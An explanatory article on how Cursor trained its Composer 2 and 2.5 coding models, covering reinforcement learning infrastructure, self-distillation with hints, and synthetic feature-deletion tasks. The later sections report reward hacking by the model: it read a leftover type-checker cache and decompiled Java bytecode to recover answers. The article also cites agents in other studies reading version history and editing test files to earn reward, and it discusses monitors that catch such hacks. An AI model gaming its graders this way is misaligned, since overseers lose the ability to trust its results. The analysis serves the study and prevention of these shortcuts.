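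Reinforcement learning changes the weights only slightly at each step, so Cursor sent just the compressed differences. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives their size as a few gigabytes, while Dzhulgakov's rough figure of a twentieth of the model would be about 50 gigabytes. The transfer usually took less than a minute, and generation paused for perhaps 30 seconds while the new weights loaded.

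### Replaying the choice of experts

A mismatch can arise even when a sample is fresh. Fireworks' software generated the rollouts, and Cursor's trainer then reprocessed the text to compute each token's probability. With the same weights, the two programs should compute the same probabilities, but computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits.

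Those tiny differences are usually harmless, but a mixture-of-experts model can amplify them. If the eighth and ninth best experts for a token have almost equal scores, a rounding error can swap them. The trainer then computes the token's probability with an expert that wasn't used to generate it, and may adjust that expert's weights.

In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), Ma, Zhang and colleagues ran a 30-billion-parameter model through standard generation and training programs and found that 94 percent of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer. Their solution, router replay, records the experts chosen during generation and makes the trainer reuse them. The trainer still computes the gating scores, so the gating component continues to learn.

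In the paper's tests, replay lowered the estimated KL divergence between the two programs from about 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 measured for a smaller conventional model. One math run with ordinary GRPO collapsed at step 120. Replay prevented such collapses but slowed training by about 3 percent. Cursor adopted the method with one change: if the trainer's own scores make a recorded expert implausible, the trainer replaces it with one of its own candidates. This further reduced the largest mismatches.

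Cursor also had to match the number formats used in training and generation. To speed up generation, it used NVFP4, which stores most values in four bits. It used a modified version of the same format for the forward pass in training, which computes the probabilities. The original format sets one of its scaling factors for a whole block of data, so a token's rounding depended on the other tokens processed with it. Training diverged until Cursor gave each token its own factor. Approximate division also made training diverge, after roughly a hundred steps. Generation doesn't involve calculating gradients, so Cursor could do that part of training in a more precise eight-bit format.

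### The simulated workplaces

In every rollout, the agent needs a computer where it can run commands without affecting anything else. Cursor used Anyrun, its internal system for running untrusted code, which also runs the cloud agents it sells. Each environment was a separate virtual machine that could hold a full set of development tools, a browser and a graphical desktop.

One Anyrun cluster can manage hundreds of thousands of these machines and start more than 500 per second. Cassano said that training might suddenly need 100,000 of them. At 500 per second, a single cluster would take a little over three minutes to start that many, and Cursor spread the work over several clusters. The system can also save a machine's complete state, including its memory, so a rollout interrupted by a fault can continue from a saved point.

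Cursor did not buy environments from the companies that specialize in them. Cassano pointed out that GitHub already has a huge number of codebases, and that a model can install what each one needs to run. Tasks that depend on other services are harder because, for example, testing a change to a database requires a running database.

Realism was important in training because, Cassano said, the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then tries tricks that earn more reward there. Cursor gave the agent the same tools as in the product and ran a separate copy of its production servers behind them. But it deliberately made certain tools stricter about their inputs during training, to teach the model to be precise, and removed others from some environments. A proxy controlled all internet access.

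### New ability or better odds

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average score by enabling it to solve new tasks or by making it more reliable at tasks it already solved occasionally. Researchers try to separate these effects by giving the model many attempts at each task and counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. This measure is called best-of-K, or pass@k, where K is the number of attempts. A model that solves a task 2 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training makes success routine, the average rises greatly, but best-of-64 has little room to improve.

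Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models solved more problems than their base models when given a few attempts at each problem, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. On one set of math problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. They concluded that the training concentrated probability on solutions the base model already had, and sometimes lost rare ones. They suggested that training agents over many turns might do better.

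Composer 2 seems to fit that suggestion. Its average and best-of-K scores both rose during reinforcement learning, on tasks Cursor had kept out of training. Rush took this as a sign that the model was "learning new solution paths rather than just concentrating on known ones." In the podcast, Cassano instead described reinforcement learning as sharpening a distribution that earlier training had widened.

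The result is not strong enough to support Rush's reading. Cursor does not specify K in its discussion, and trained models also beat base models at small K in Yue and colleagues' experiments. A rising curve contradicts their finding only if K is large enough for the base model to have caught up. Cursor also started from Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI had already trained with reinforcement learning, rather than from a base model.

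A 2026 paper by Zhai, Shao and colleagues, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gives Cursor's interpretation some support for agents in particular. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions that required two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first, the original model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts and the trained model solved 81. On math problems without tools, both solved 84. But on the search questions, the trained model gained five and lost one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

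*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison across four kinds of interactive task, including coding. The trained models stayed ahead as K grew if they had enough turns, but with few turns their lead shrank and sometimes reversed. The trained model's individual steps were no better than the original's. From the same point in a coding task, it made the better next move 46.8 percent of the time. After the researchers inserted an error, it made the better move 67.3 percent of the time and completed 38.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 22.9 percent for the original model. These experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model, but better recovery from errors is a plausible benefit for Composer too, because long coding sessions almost always include mistakes.

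Over many steps, new ability becomes harder to distinguish from better odds. Suppose a task takes 50 correct choices in a row and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. It completes the task in 0.5 percent of attempts and has a 28 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each choice to 99 percent, the model succeeds in 61 percent of attempts and almost certainly at least once in 64. Best-of-K rises steeply even though the model could already make every correct choice before training. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their models. The original model assigned the trained model's individual actions nearly the same probability as its own, but complete successful rollouts were far more probable under the trained model.

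Work on mathematics also suggests that changing a small share of tokens can account for much of the improvement from reinforcement learning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) replaced a base model's token with the trained model's preferred one wherever their top choices differed, which was at about 4 percent of positions. This recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from training, and with 256 attempts the combined models solved more problems than the trained model alone.

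Others argue that many small improvements can add up to a real skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) contends that reinforcement learning improves steps the model can already do and combines them into solutions that the base model never produced. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary training stalls on problems the model never solves, because the model gets no reward to learn from, and that a graded sequence of tasks can overcome this. Cursor moved toward such a sequence by increasing its share of harder tasks.

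The distinction matters less for programmers than for theory, because a solution that turns up once in 200 attempts is useless in practice. It matters more for Cursor's plans, because if reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities reliable, the base model limits how much Composer can improve, and Composer 2.5 has the same base as Composer 2. A comparison with Kimi K2.5 in the same harness, at several hundred attempts per task, would show how close the training has come to that limit. Cursor has not published one for either version of Composer.

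## Correcting single mistakes with textual hints

In the reinforcement learning described so far, all the tokens in a rollout share one advantage. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added targeted textual feedback, which uses short hints to correct single messages. The method is meant for mistakes confined to one place in a rollout, such as a bad tool call, a confusing explanation or a lapse in style.

### Why one reward misses a small mistake

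Cursor illustrates the problem with a long rollout in which the model makes hundreds of tool calls, including one to a tool that the harness does not offer. The harness returns a "Tool not found" error, but the model goes on to make valid calls and may still finish the task, so the mistake has almost no effect on the final reward. Training can easily cause such mistakes. For Composer 2, Cursor removed tools from some of the training environments, and a model that has learned to use a tool may still call it where it is missing.

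If the rollout earns a higher reward than its group's average, the shared advantage makes the bad call more likely. Over enough rollouts, training should make the call less likely, since attempts without the error earn slightly more on average, but this could take a great many. Suppose the error lowers the expected reward by 0.005, while rewards for the same task vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference in average reward would only be as large as its standard error after about 20,000 rollouts with the error and 20,000 without it.

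Penalizing only the faulty turn would avoid this dilution, but it would just make the wrong tool less likely. A hint can give the model information about the right tool.

### From the hint to the new weights

The method starts with a message in which the model could have behaved better. If the model tried to call a nonexistent tool, the error message shows where the mistake happened. A person or a model has to judge whether an explanation is confusing, and Cursor has not described how it does this.

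Cursor then writes a hint and inserts it into the context of the faulty message. In Cursor's example, the hint begins "Reminder: Available tools…" and then lists the tools. The model's probabilities with the hint serve as the teacher, and its probabilities without it serve as the student. Because the hint lists the valid tools, the teacher gives the nonexistent tool a lower probability and a suitable replacement a higher one.

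A KL loss then moves the student toward the teacher, for that turn only. The ordinary reinforcement learning objective still covers the whole rollout.

In most published versions of this technique, the teacher only assigns probabilities at each point of the message the student already wrote. The hint makes the teacher's input longer, so the same token has different positions in the teacher's and student's inputs. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) therefore matches tokens by their place within the recorded action.

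TechTalks' *How Cursor's Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a pipeline that pauses the rollout at the mistake, injects the hint and then resumes. That does not fit Cursor's example, in which the model receives the error and keeps working without a hint. Correcting a recorded message afterwards also takes little compute, because calculating probabilities for existing text is much faster than generating new text. If the hint comes directly before the faulty message, the software could reuse its computation for everything before the hint.

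### The loss and a worked example

Cursor has not published its exact loss. The general formula comes from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*:

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( πθ(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ stopgrad[ πθ(· | x, f, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ] )

Here x is the task, f the feedback and y the text the model wrote. The dot stands for all possible next tokens. The stopgrad operation treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Without it, training could also close the gap by teaching the model to ignore the feedback.

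To fit Cursor's description, x would be the context before the faulty message, f the hint, and the sum would run over that message's tokens. A natural way to combine this with the ordinary objective is

L_total = L_RL + β L_hint

where β sets the strength of the correction. Cursor has published neither a weight like β nor the direction of its KL divergence, and it has not said whether a fixed template, a person or a model writes the hints.

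An example with invented numbers shows what the loss does. The example treats choosing a tool as a single step, although a tool's name may take several tokens.

| Next step | Student, without the hint | Teacher, with the hint | Log of teacher ÷ student | Student after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent tool | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 | 0.44 |
| Right tool | 0.30 | 0.85 | +1.04 | 0.45 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 |

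The KL divergence from student to teacher is

0.6 × log(0.6/0.05) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.85) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.1) ≈ 1.49 − 0.31 + 0 = 1.18 nats

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The last column shows the result of one gradient step of size 0.5 on the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The probability of the nonexistent tool falls by 0.16, that of the right tool rises by 0.15, and the divergence falls to 0.67. The probability of "anything else" rises slightly above its target of 0.10, and further steps would bring it back to the target.

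If a penalty only lowered the nonexistent tool's probability to 0.05, the right tool would rise to 0.71 and everything else to 0.24, because the freed probability would be split between them in their old ratio of three to one. With the hint, nearly all of it goes to the right tool.

Hübotter and colleagues show that the gradient of their loss has the same form as the reinforcement learning update, with the log ratios in the table replacing the rollout's advantage. Every possible token at every position therefore gets its own advantage, which is zero when the student and teacher give that token the same probability.

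The direction of the divergence affects which mistakes the method can fix. In the example, the divergence is 0.76 nats from teacher to student and 1.18 from student to teacher. The student-to-teacher form weights each option by the student's own probability, so it has little effect on options that the student almost never chooses. If the student initially gave the right tool a probability of 0.001 and the nonexistent one 0.899, the push on the right tool's score would be about 90 times weaker than with the teacher-to-student form. A model trained with the student-to-teacher form would mainly learn to prefer alternatives that it already sometimes chooses.

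### Where the idea comes from

In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. The training text often comes from the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, so the corrections apply to situations the student actually reaches. Several large developers do this with separate teachers. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V4 learned from specialist models for different domains, and cites Composer 2.5 as a model that acts as its own teacher.

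Self-distillation does not need a stronger model as the teacher, because the teacher's advantage comes entirely from extra information in its context. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the method as combining distillation's detailed supervision with reinforcement learning's use of the model's own attempts.

A footnote in Cursor's post cites three earlier papers, according to Codeseys' *Composer 2.5 Recipe → Replication Framework* (2026), the notes of a project trying to reproduce the training. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, by Zhao and others, the teacher receives privileged information such as the correct answer to a problem. Hübotter and colleagues extended the approach to feedback of any kind, including error messages. The third paper uses demonstrations to teach a model new skills without damaging its old ones. Codeseys points out that Cursor cited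 Hübotter and colleagues as background and did not say it used their algorithm.

The approach depends on the model doing better with the extra information than without it. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* includes a test of this on tool calls, which Cursor's example also involves. According to a passage from the paper quoted on Hacker News, a 7-billion-parameter model picked the correct call in 42 percent of cases by itself and in 100 percent with a suitable demonstration. A list of available tools gives away less than a demonstration, but ruling out a tool that is not on the list is also easier than picking the correct call.

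*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a related method. The model receives feedback on its first answer and writes a second one, and training uses the second answers to improve first attempts. This can teach the model a whole corrected solution, but it requires generating more text.

### Results on code and tool use

Hübotter and colleagues tested their self-distillation method on 131 programming contest problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. The model, Qwen3-8B, wrote solutions and received feedback such as runtime errors and failed tests, plus one of its own successful solutions when it had found one. It solved 27.9 percent of the problems before training, 41.2 percent after training with GRPO and 48.8 percent after self-distillation. Self-distillation reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated solutions. The feedback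 came from a random half of the tests used for the final scoring, so the experiment measures how well the model learned these problems more than how well it would solve new ones.

One variant averaged the teacher's judgment over each whole answer, which removed the information about where the mistake was. It still beat GRPO, but by less than the full method did, so part of the gain came from the richer feedback itself and part from applying it token by token.

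Their tests on choosing tool calls were less favorable to self-distillation. After five hours of training, Qwen3-8B reached 68.5 percent with self-distillation and 67.7 percent with GRPO. Olmo3-7B-Instruct did worse with self-distillation, reaching 62.1 percent compared with 65.0 percent with GRPO. These tests are only a rough guide to Cursor's method because the feedback was a successful attempt at the same question, not a hint about the mistake.

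The method's advantage over GRPO on the programming problems grew with model size, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with GRPO. Larger models tend to make better use of information in their context, so the method may suit a model as large as Composer. Results also depended on the teacher's weights. When the teacher used the student's latest weights, accuracy peaked at 36.1 percent and training eventually diverged. Accuracy reached 49.3 percent with a teacher based on a slow-moving average of the weights, and 48.8 percent with one frozen at the start. Cursor has not said which kind of teacher it used. Its corrections cover single turns, so a teacher with current weights might cause fewer problems than in these experiments, where the loss covered the entire answer.

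The closest published counterpart to Cursor's method is HINT, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested on multi-turn agents in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*. After each rollout, the model reads the complete record and writes a short diagnosis of each turn where it finds something useful to note. The teacher then scores the original turn with the diagnosis, the tool's response and the final outcome in its context, but not the later actions.

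On a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop, a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 27.2 percent of tasks before training, 33.2 percent after GRPO and 34.9 percent after HINT. HINT used one rollout per task instead of GRPO's eight and took about half the GPU time. The difference in success between the two methods is only two of the 115 test tasks, so the saving in computation is the stronger result. Results were similar for a 30-billion-parameter model, which succeeded in 47.9 percent of tasks after GRPO and 50.1 percent after HINT.

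One of the paper's examples shows why a hint can do more than an error message. An agent without a customer's details makes up a name and postal code and searches for the customer, and the tool returns a message that no such user was found. The teacher mostly corrects the made-up details when it has only this message in its context, but a diagnosis shifts the correction to the earlier decision to use that search tool.

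About a third of the diagnoses were wrong or empty, yet training still worked. A bad diagnosis affects HINT only by shifting the teacher's probabilities. When Liu and colleagues instead trained the model to copy the corrected actions proposed in the diagnoses, success fell to 29.1 percent. Cursor's method also uses the hint only as context for the teacher, so it should work even if some hints are bad.

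### How much to put in the hint

Giving the teacher more information can make training less effective. In the same customer-service tests, a teacher with a complete successful demonstration in its context lowered success to 22.5 percent, below the untrained model's rate. The researchers attribute this to the teacher favoring actions that matched the demonstration, even where the student's situation called for something else.

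Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They compared 16 kinds of extra information on three agent benchmarks and found that records of successful attempts generally worked better than summaries and other condensed advice. The two papers used the same 4-billion-parameter model and closely related customer-service tasks, but different losses and training settings, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflict. The conflict may matter little for Cursor, because the condensed advice in this study concerned a whole task, whereas Cursor's hints concern one message.

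The study also found that training helped most when the extra information lowered the student's probabilities specifically at steps that a judge had marked as errors. How closely the reductions matched those steps correlated positively with performance after training in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, but the correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.94. For Composer 2.5, Cursor applies its loss only to the message it has selected, which should satisfy this condition as long as it selects the right one.

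Switching to a stronger writer model changed the result by as much as 36 percentage points for condensed advice on one benchmark of simulated household tasks. When the same student was given records of successful attempts instead, the choice of writer changed the result by at most 3.2 points. A simple program can write a reliable list of tools, but advice on a confusing explanation depends much more on its author. Cursor has not disclosed the source of its hints, which leaves the most doubt about advice of this kind.

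### When the teacher's preference is a poor guide

A teacher's probabilities show how the extra information changes the model's predictions, but not directly whether a token makes success more likely. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely the two match on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. For each solution, a judge model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one. The researchers then scored each token by how much more likely it was with the helpful explanation than with the wrong one.

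Correct solutions had higher averages on these token scores than incorrect ones 50.5 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. Ordinary GRPO brought the model to 64.2 percent accuracy, while five ways of adding the token scores to the outcome reward left it between 24.2 and 33.9 percent. A judge model given the same material picked the better solution about 94 percent of the time, so the explanations did contain useful information that the token probabilities failed to capture.

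When the teacher had the correct answer to a biology question in its context, the scores ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones 81 to 92 percent of the time. Self-distillation then raised accuracy by 27 to 28 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking whether the scores distinguish good attempts from bad ones before using the scores for training.

This problem should be small in Cursor's own example. A call to a nonexistent tool always fails, so lowering its probability is right whatever happens later in the rollout. The problem is more serious for hints about strategy, such as advice to read the logs before editing, because the advice may be wrong for the particular bug. For hints about style, the final outcome is a poor test of the hint, and the training can only be as good as the preference behind it.

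Leakage is a related failure, in which the student learns to act as if it had information that it will not have in use. *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs that improve early and then gradually decline as the student picks up shortcuts tied to the teacher's answers. A hint that named the faulty line of code could have this effect by encouraging the model to guess where bugs are instead of looking for them. A list of tools is much safer because the harness already gives the model instructions about its tools, so the hint mostly draws attention to something the student could have used anyway.

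*DemoPSD*'s remedy is to mix the student's own probabilities into the target, with a larger share where student and teacher disagree strongly. That would be a poor fit for correcting a call to a nonexistent tool, because the strong disagreement there is the correction Cursor wants.

A teacher can also pass on preferences unrelated to the feedback. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (Moeini, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the teacher's probabilities with and without the feedback, uses only the difference to adjust the student's, and limits the factor by which each probability can change. In the tool example, the target would be 0.24 for the nonexistent tool and 0.66 for the right one, a smaller correction than 0.05 and 0.85. This assumes a strength setting of 1 and uses the student's probabilities in place of the teacher's without the hint. If Cursor's teacher and student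 have identical weights, they differ only through the hint, and much of this problem disappears. But the hint's wording could still affect the model's tone or phrasing in the rest of the message.

Shen, Huang and colleagues found in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) that the training signal rewarded generic text, such as the word "import" at the start of a program, about as strongly as choices that mattered for the problem. They estimate the generic part of the signal by placing other problems in the teacher's context, then subtract it. Cursor limits the loss to one message, which keeps such side effects out of the rest of the rollout but not out of the message itself.

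### Keeping the outcome in charge

In long rollouts, replacing the outcome reward with self-distillation can be worse than leaving credit assignment coarse. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBSD*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to answer questions through long web searches. It scored 31.75 percent on their validation set before reinforcement learning, 38.25 after GRPO and 33.25 after plain self-distillation. Their own method reached 40.87. It uses the teacher only to adjust how much of the rollout's advantage each turn receives:

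Ãₜ = wₜ A

The weight wₜ stays within a fixed range around 1, so the outcome still decides whether training reinforces or penalizes a rollout. This protects against a misleading teacher, but it could not correct the call to a nonexistent tool in Cursor's example if the rollout succeeded. The advantage would be positive, so training would still make the bad call more likely, though by a smaller amount. Cursor's separate KL loss can make the call less likely even when the task succeeds.

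Experiments give some support to Cursor's decision to keep the reinforcement learning objective. Zou and colleagues found that a weighted mixture of GRPO and self-distillation could beat GRPO alone when the teacher had the most effective kind of information. Hübotter and colleagues found that a mixture helped a very small model but did slightly worse than self-distillation alone at 8 billion parameters. But their experiments used short programming problems with detailed feedback, and a teacher that comments on one turn of a long rollout cannot replace a test of the finished code.

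Evidence on whether self-distillation damages a model's other abilities is mixed. Hübotter and colleagues found that the average score on unrelated tests fell from 43.5 before training to 42.4 after self-distillation and 41.8 after GRPO. *Denser ≠ Better*, a study of models trained on one task after another, found that the same self-distillation method caused much more forgetting than GRPO. Cursor's corrections apply to few tokens per rollout, and the main objective would counteract any loss of coding ability, but neither paper tested that combination.

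When training Composer 2, a mixture-of-experts model, Cursor made the trainer reuse the experts chosen during generation. Those experts were chosen for the input without the hint, so imposing them on the teacher, whose input includes the hint, could distort its probabilities. Tian and colleagues turn off this reuse when they compare teacher and student, but keep it for the main update. Cursor has not said how it handled this in Composer 2.5.

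Cursor has not published an ablation, a comparison of otherwise identical training runs with and without the hints. It applied the method to behaviors from coding style to communication but reported no measurements of the results. The most direct test of its own example would be to compare how often the model calls nonexistent tools before and after training with the hints. Composer 2.5's benchmark scores cannot isolate the effect of the hints, because Cursor also changed the pretraining and the tasks. A mistake too small to affect the reward in training may also be too small to affect a benchmark score.

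## Synthetic tasks and the shortcuts the model found

During reinforcement learning, Composer 2.5 reached the point where it solved most of its training problems, according to Cursor's post. Those problems then taught it little, because attempts that all earn the same reward have no advantage over one another. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that all G attempts succeed is

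pᴳ

If the model solves a task 70 percent of the time, the chance that all 16 attempts succeed is 0.3 percent. That chance rises to 19 percent at a success rate of 90 percent, and to 85 percent at 99 percent. When every attempt succeeds, differences in style and length still produce small advantages, but these would not help the model solve harder problems.

Harder tasks help only up to a point. A model that solves a task 1 percent of the time fails all 16 attempts in 85 percent of groups, and again learns nothing from those groups. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Maco-RL* when they trained 27-billion-parameter models on several kinds of agent task. A screening model failed all eight attempts on 83 percent of their feature-building tasks. They gave unsolved tasks a fixed, limited share of training. Among the other tasks, they favored those the model had recently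 solved about a quarter of the time. Cursor has not explained how it judged the difficulty of a newly created task.

Cursor said Composer 2.5 used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, but did not give either total. The number could have risen from 1,000 to 25,000 or from 40,000 to a million. Cursor also did not say what share of the training set was synthetic tasks.

The number of tasks is a poor guide to their value. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned features of open-source projects into training tasks for MiMo-V2.5, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. After training on 1,000, 3,000 and 5,545 checked tasks, the model solved 17.6, 19.1 and 21.7 percent of DeepSWE, a benchmark of software repairs. After training on about 8,000 tasks that had not been cleaned and filtered, it solved 17.1 percent, less than with 1,000 checked tasks.

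### Deleting a feature and asking for it back

Cursor used several methods to make synthetic tasks from real codebases, but described only one, feature deletion. An agent receives a codebase with many tests and deletes code and files to remove a specific feature while keeping the rest of the program working. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests determine the reward. In Cursor's account, the deletion only prepares the task, though *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives it as the example of a training task.

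Two published methods, *CodeMidas* and *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), fill in the steps that Cursor left out. *FeatureBench* used deletion to build a benchmark. To follow a feature through the process, suppose a program for managing a public library's loans has 300 tests, 12 of which check the calculation of late fees.

The deletion agent first has to find which code belongs to the feature. The late-fee code uses a function that reads dates, but so does the code for renewals. Zhou and colleagues handle this by running the tests and recording which functions call which. The agent leaves in place any function that other features' tests also reach, so it keeps the date function and deletes the fee calculation and the command that prints a borrower's fees.

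The task is then checked. Without the feature, the 12 late-fee tests must fail and the other 288 must pass. When the deleted code is restored, all 300 must pass. Ye and colleagues run their version of this check on two fresh copies of the stripped codebase and four of the restored one, which catches tests that pass or fail at random.

The model also needs a description of the missing feature, such as a fine of 20 cents for each day a book is late, after two free days, up to 10 dollars. A fair description also includes the function's signature, meaning its name, inputs and outputs. If the tests pass in a due date and a return date but the model's function takes a loan record, the tests fail even if the arithmetic is right. Zhou and colleagues state the signatures in every task for this reason.

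The model attempts the task, say, 16 times. One attempt charges for the two free days and fails a late-fee test. Another changes the date function and breaks renewals, so it fails one of the other 288 tests. If four attempts pass every test and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average gives each successful attempt an advantage of 0.75 and each failed one an advantage of −0.25.

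Cursor has not said whether Composer could see the tests while it worked. Ye and colleagues keep them out of the environment until grading.

### What rebuilding teaches and what it leaves out

A model that rebuilds a feature has to read the surrounding code, fit its work into it and avoid breaking other parts. The *CodeMidas* experiment suggests that this practice also helps with other tasks. Training raised MiMo-V2.5's score from 10.0 to 21.7 percent on DeepSWE and from 63.7 to 72.2 percent on Terminal-Bench v2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Late in training, the model made about 40 read and search requests before its first edit, up from 27 early on. It also ran a slightly wider range of checks after its last edit.

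The tasks are realistic in size. The median original solution in *CodeMidas* has 142 lines, and the median CursorBench task involves changing 181. But the median CursorBench request is 390 characters long, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, and omits many details. A deletion task cannot be that vague, because its tests pass only if the code behaves like the original feature.

In the library example, the original developers had already chosen the free days and the limit. An engineer told only to "add late fees" has to ask about these rules or choose them, and also decide where to store the fees and how to handle holidays. The stripped codebase also helps with the design, since it was built around the missing feature. It may still record return dates in the form that the fee calculation needs. The tests also don't measure whether the new code will be easy to maintain.

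Practice with unclear requests is hard to automate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, an earlier post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, says that simulating a user's computer is much easier than simulating the user. Cursor's other training tasks, which reflect what developers ask for, may partly make up for this.

Another weakness of deletion tasks is that they can reward memorization. Cassano described public code on GitHub as a source of training environments, but such code is also often used in pretraining. A model that has already seen the deleted feature could reproduce it from memory and earn full reward.

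### Two shortcuts

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended work. Cursor reported that Composer 2.5 found increasingly sophisticated workarounds as it became more capable, and gave two examples.

The first involved a Python type checker, a program that looks for mismatches such as text where a function expects a number. Type checkers often save their findings in a cache so that the next run is faster. In one task, the deletion removed a function but left the cache behind. The model worked out the cache's file format and recovered the function's signature. In the library example, this would reveal the inputs of the late-fee function, which the model was supposed to work out from the description and the remaining code.

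In the other example, the model found Java bytecode, the compiled form in which Java programs run. Bytecode keeps much of the original structure, including the names of classes and methods, so the model could decompile it into readable source code. It used this to reconstruct a third-party API, the functions that an outside library offers to other programs. It could then copy an interface that the task presumably required it to work out. Cursor did not describe the task, so it is unclear whether the bytecode contained the deleted feature itself or only a library that the feature used.

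Outside training, neither action would necessarily be wrong. Engineers do decompile libraries that lack documentation, and someone who had lost a source file would be glad to find part of it in a cache. Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a similar borderline case at the AI company Poolside in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. An agent with a graphics task found a related program on its author's website and drew on it. They did not consider this clear cheating, because engineers normally use solved problems to help with new ones. Cursor's examples are reward hacking because the training was meant to improve the model's programming, but the reward reinforced searching for leftover files instead.

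The first case may also reflect a flaw in the task. If the description had included the signature, the model would have had no reason to look for it. If the tests depended on a signature that the model could not infer from the remaining code, using the cache may have been the only reliable way to pass.

*One to More, More to One* (2026) separates two kinds of reward hacking in coding tasks. In verifier exploitation, the agent tampers with the tests or the software that runs them so that a wrong solution earns the reward. In solution leakage, it finds the existing answer. Cursor's examples are closer to leakage, although a signature is only a small part of a solution. The paper's defense moves the agent's code into a fresh environment before adding the tests, which defeats most tampering. It would not have stopped either of Cursor's examples, because the leaked information would already have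 been part of the agent's code by the time it was graded.

Deletion tasks are prone to leakage because the environment contained the complete answer shortly before the model started the task. Compilers, type checkers and test runs all leave files behind, and the deletion agent has to run the tests to check its own work. Cursor could not erase every compiled file, because the program needs its libraries to run.

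### How much of the reward can come from leaks

Zhang and colleagues measured the problem on very similar tasks. They adapted the *FeatureBench* method to create training tasks in which the model builds a feature across several files and earns a reward only if all the required tests pass. In one early run, the model used leftover copies of the solution in 12.3 percent of rollouts and 42.8 percent of those that earned a reward. It found the copies in build folders, duplicate source directories and installation packages.

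These two figures also show how strongly the training favored the shortcut. Dividing the share of rewarded rollouts by the share of all rollouts, for those with and without leaked code, gives

(0.428 / 0.123) ÷ (0.572 / 0.877) ≈ 5.3

A rollout that used leaked code was therefore about five times as likely to earn a reward. Leaks may have been more common in easier tasks, which could explain part of the gap. But when the model can rarely solve a task without a shortcut, a rollout that succeeds with one scores well above its group's average and receives a large advantage. Cursor's search for harder tasks may have strengthened this incentive to use shortcuts.

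Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files, but did not report how often the model found other leaks. *LEGO-RL* (2026) measured other shortcuts in the training of coding agents before defenses were added. Agents read the project's version history, which can contain the finished fix, at rates between 4.6 and 20.5 percent, and edited the test files at rates between 2.4 and 19.4 percent. *Avalon-M1* (2026) found the finished implementation still on the project's main branch in 519 of 2,698 coding tasks, and also found that closing one route often just moved the hacking to another.

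None of these rates applies directly to Composer 2.5, because the models, tasks and precautions differ, and a cached signature helps a model less than a copy of the whole solution. The rates still show that leaks can account for a large part of the reward before anyone cleans up the environments.

### How Cursor found the shortcuts

The training reward cannot reveal a hack because, as Jackson and colleagues write, a model that cheats in a simulated environment "simply posts a higher score". Someone has to examine how the model earned that score. Cursor found and diagnosed the two shortcuts with what it calls "agentic monitoring tools". It has not described these tools, but they are probably language models that read rollouts and flag suspicious steps.

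Poolside's experience shows that such tools are useful but limited. One of its models jumped by 20 percent over a weekend of training, to about 64 percent on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, without similar gains elsewhere. The model turned out to be using solutions in the version history. Adams and colleagues found that language models with good instructions were highly effective at flagging particular kinds of hack, but only kinds that people already knew about, so they also review samples of rollouts for new ones. Cursor's tools evidently caught some unusual behavior, but the company has not published an estimate of how much they missed.

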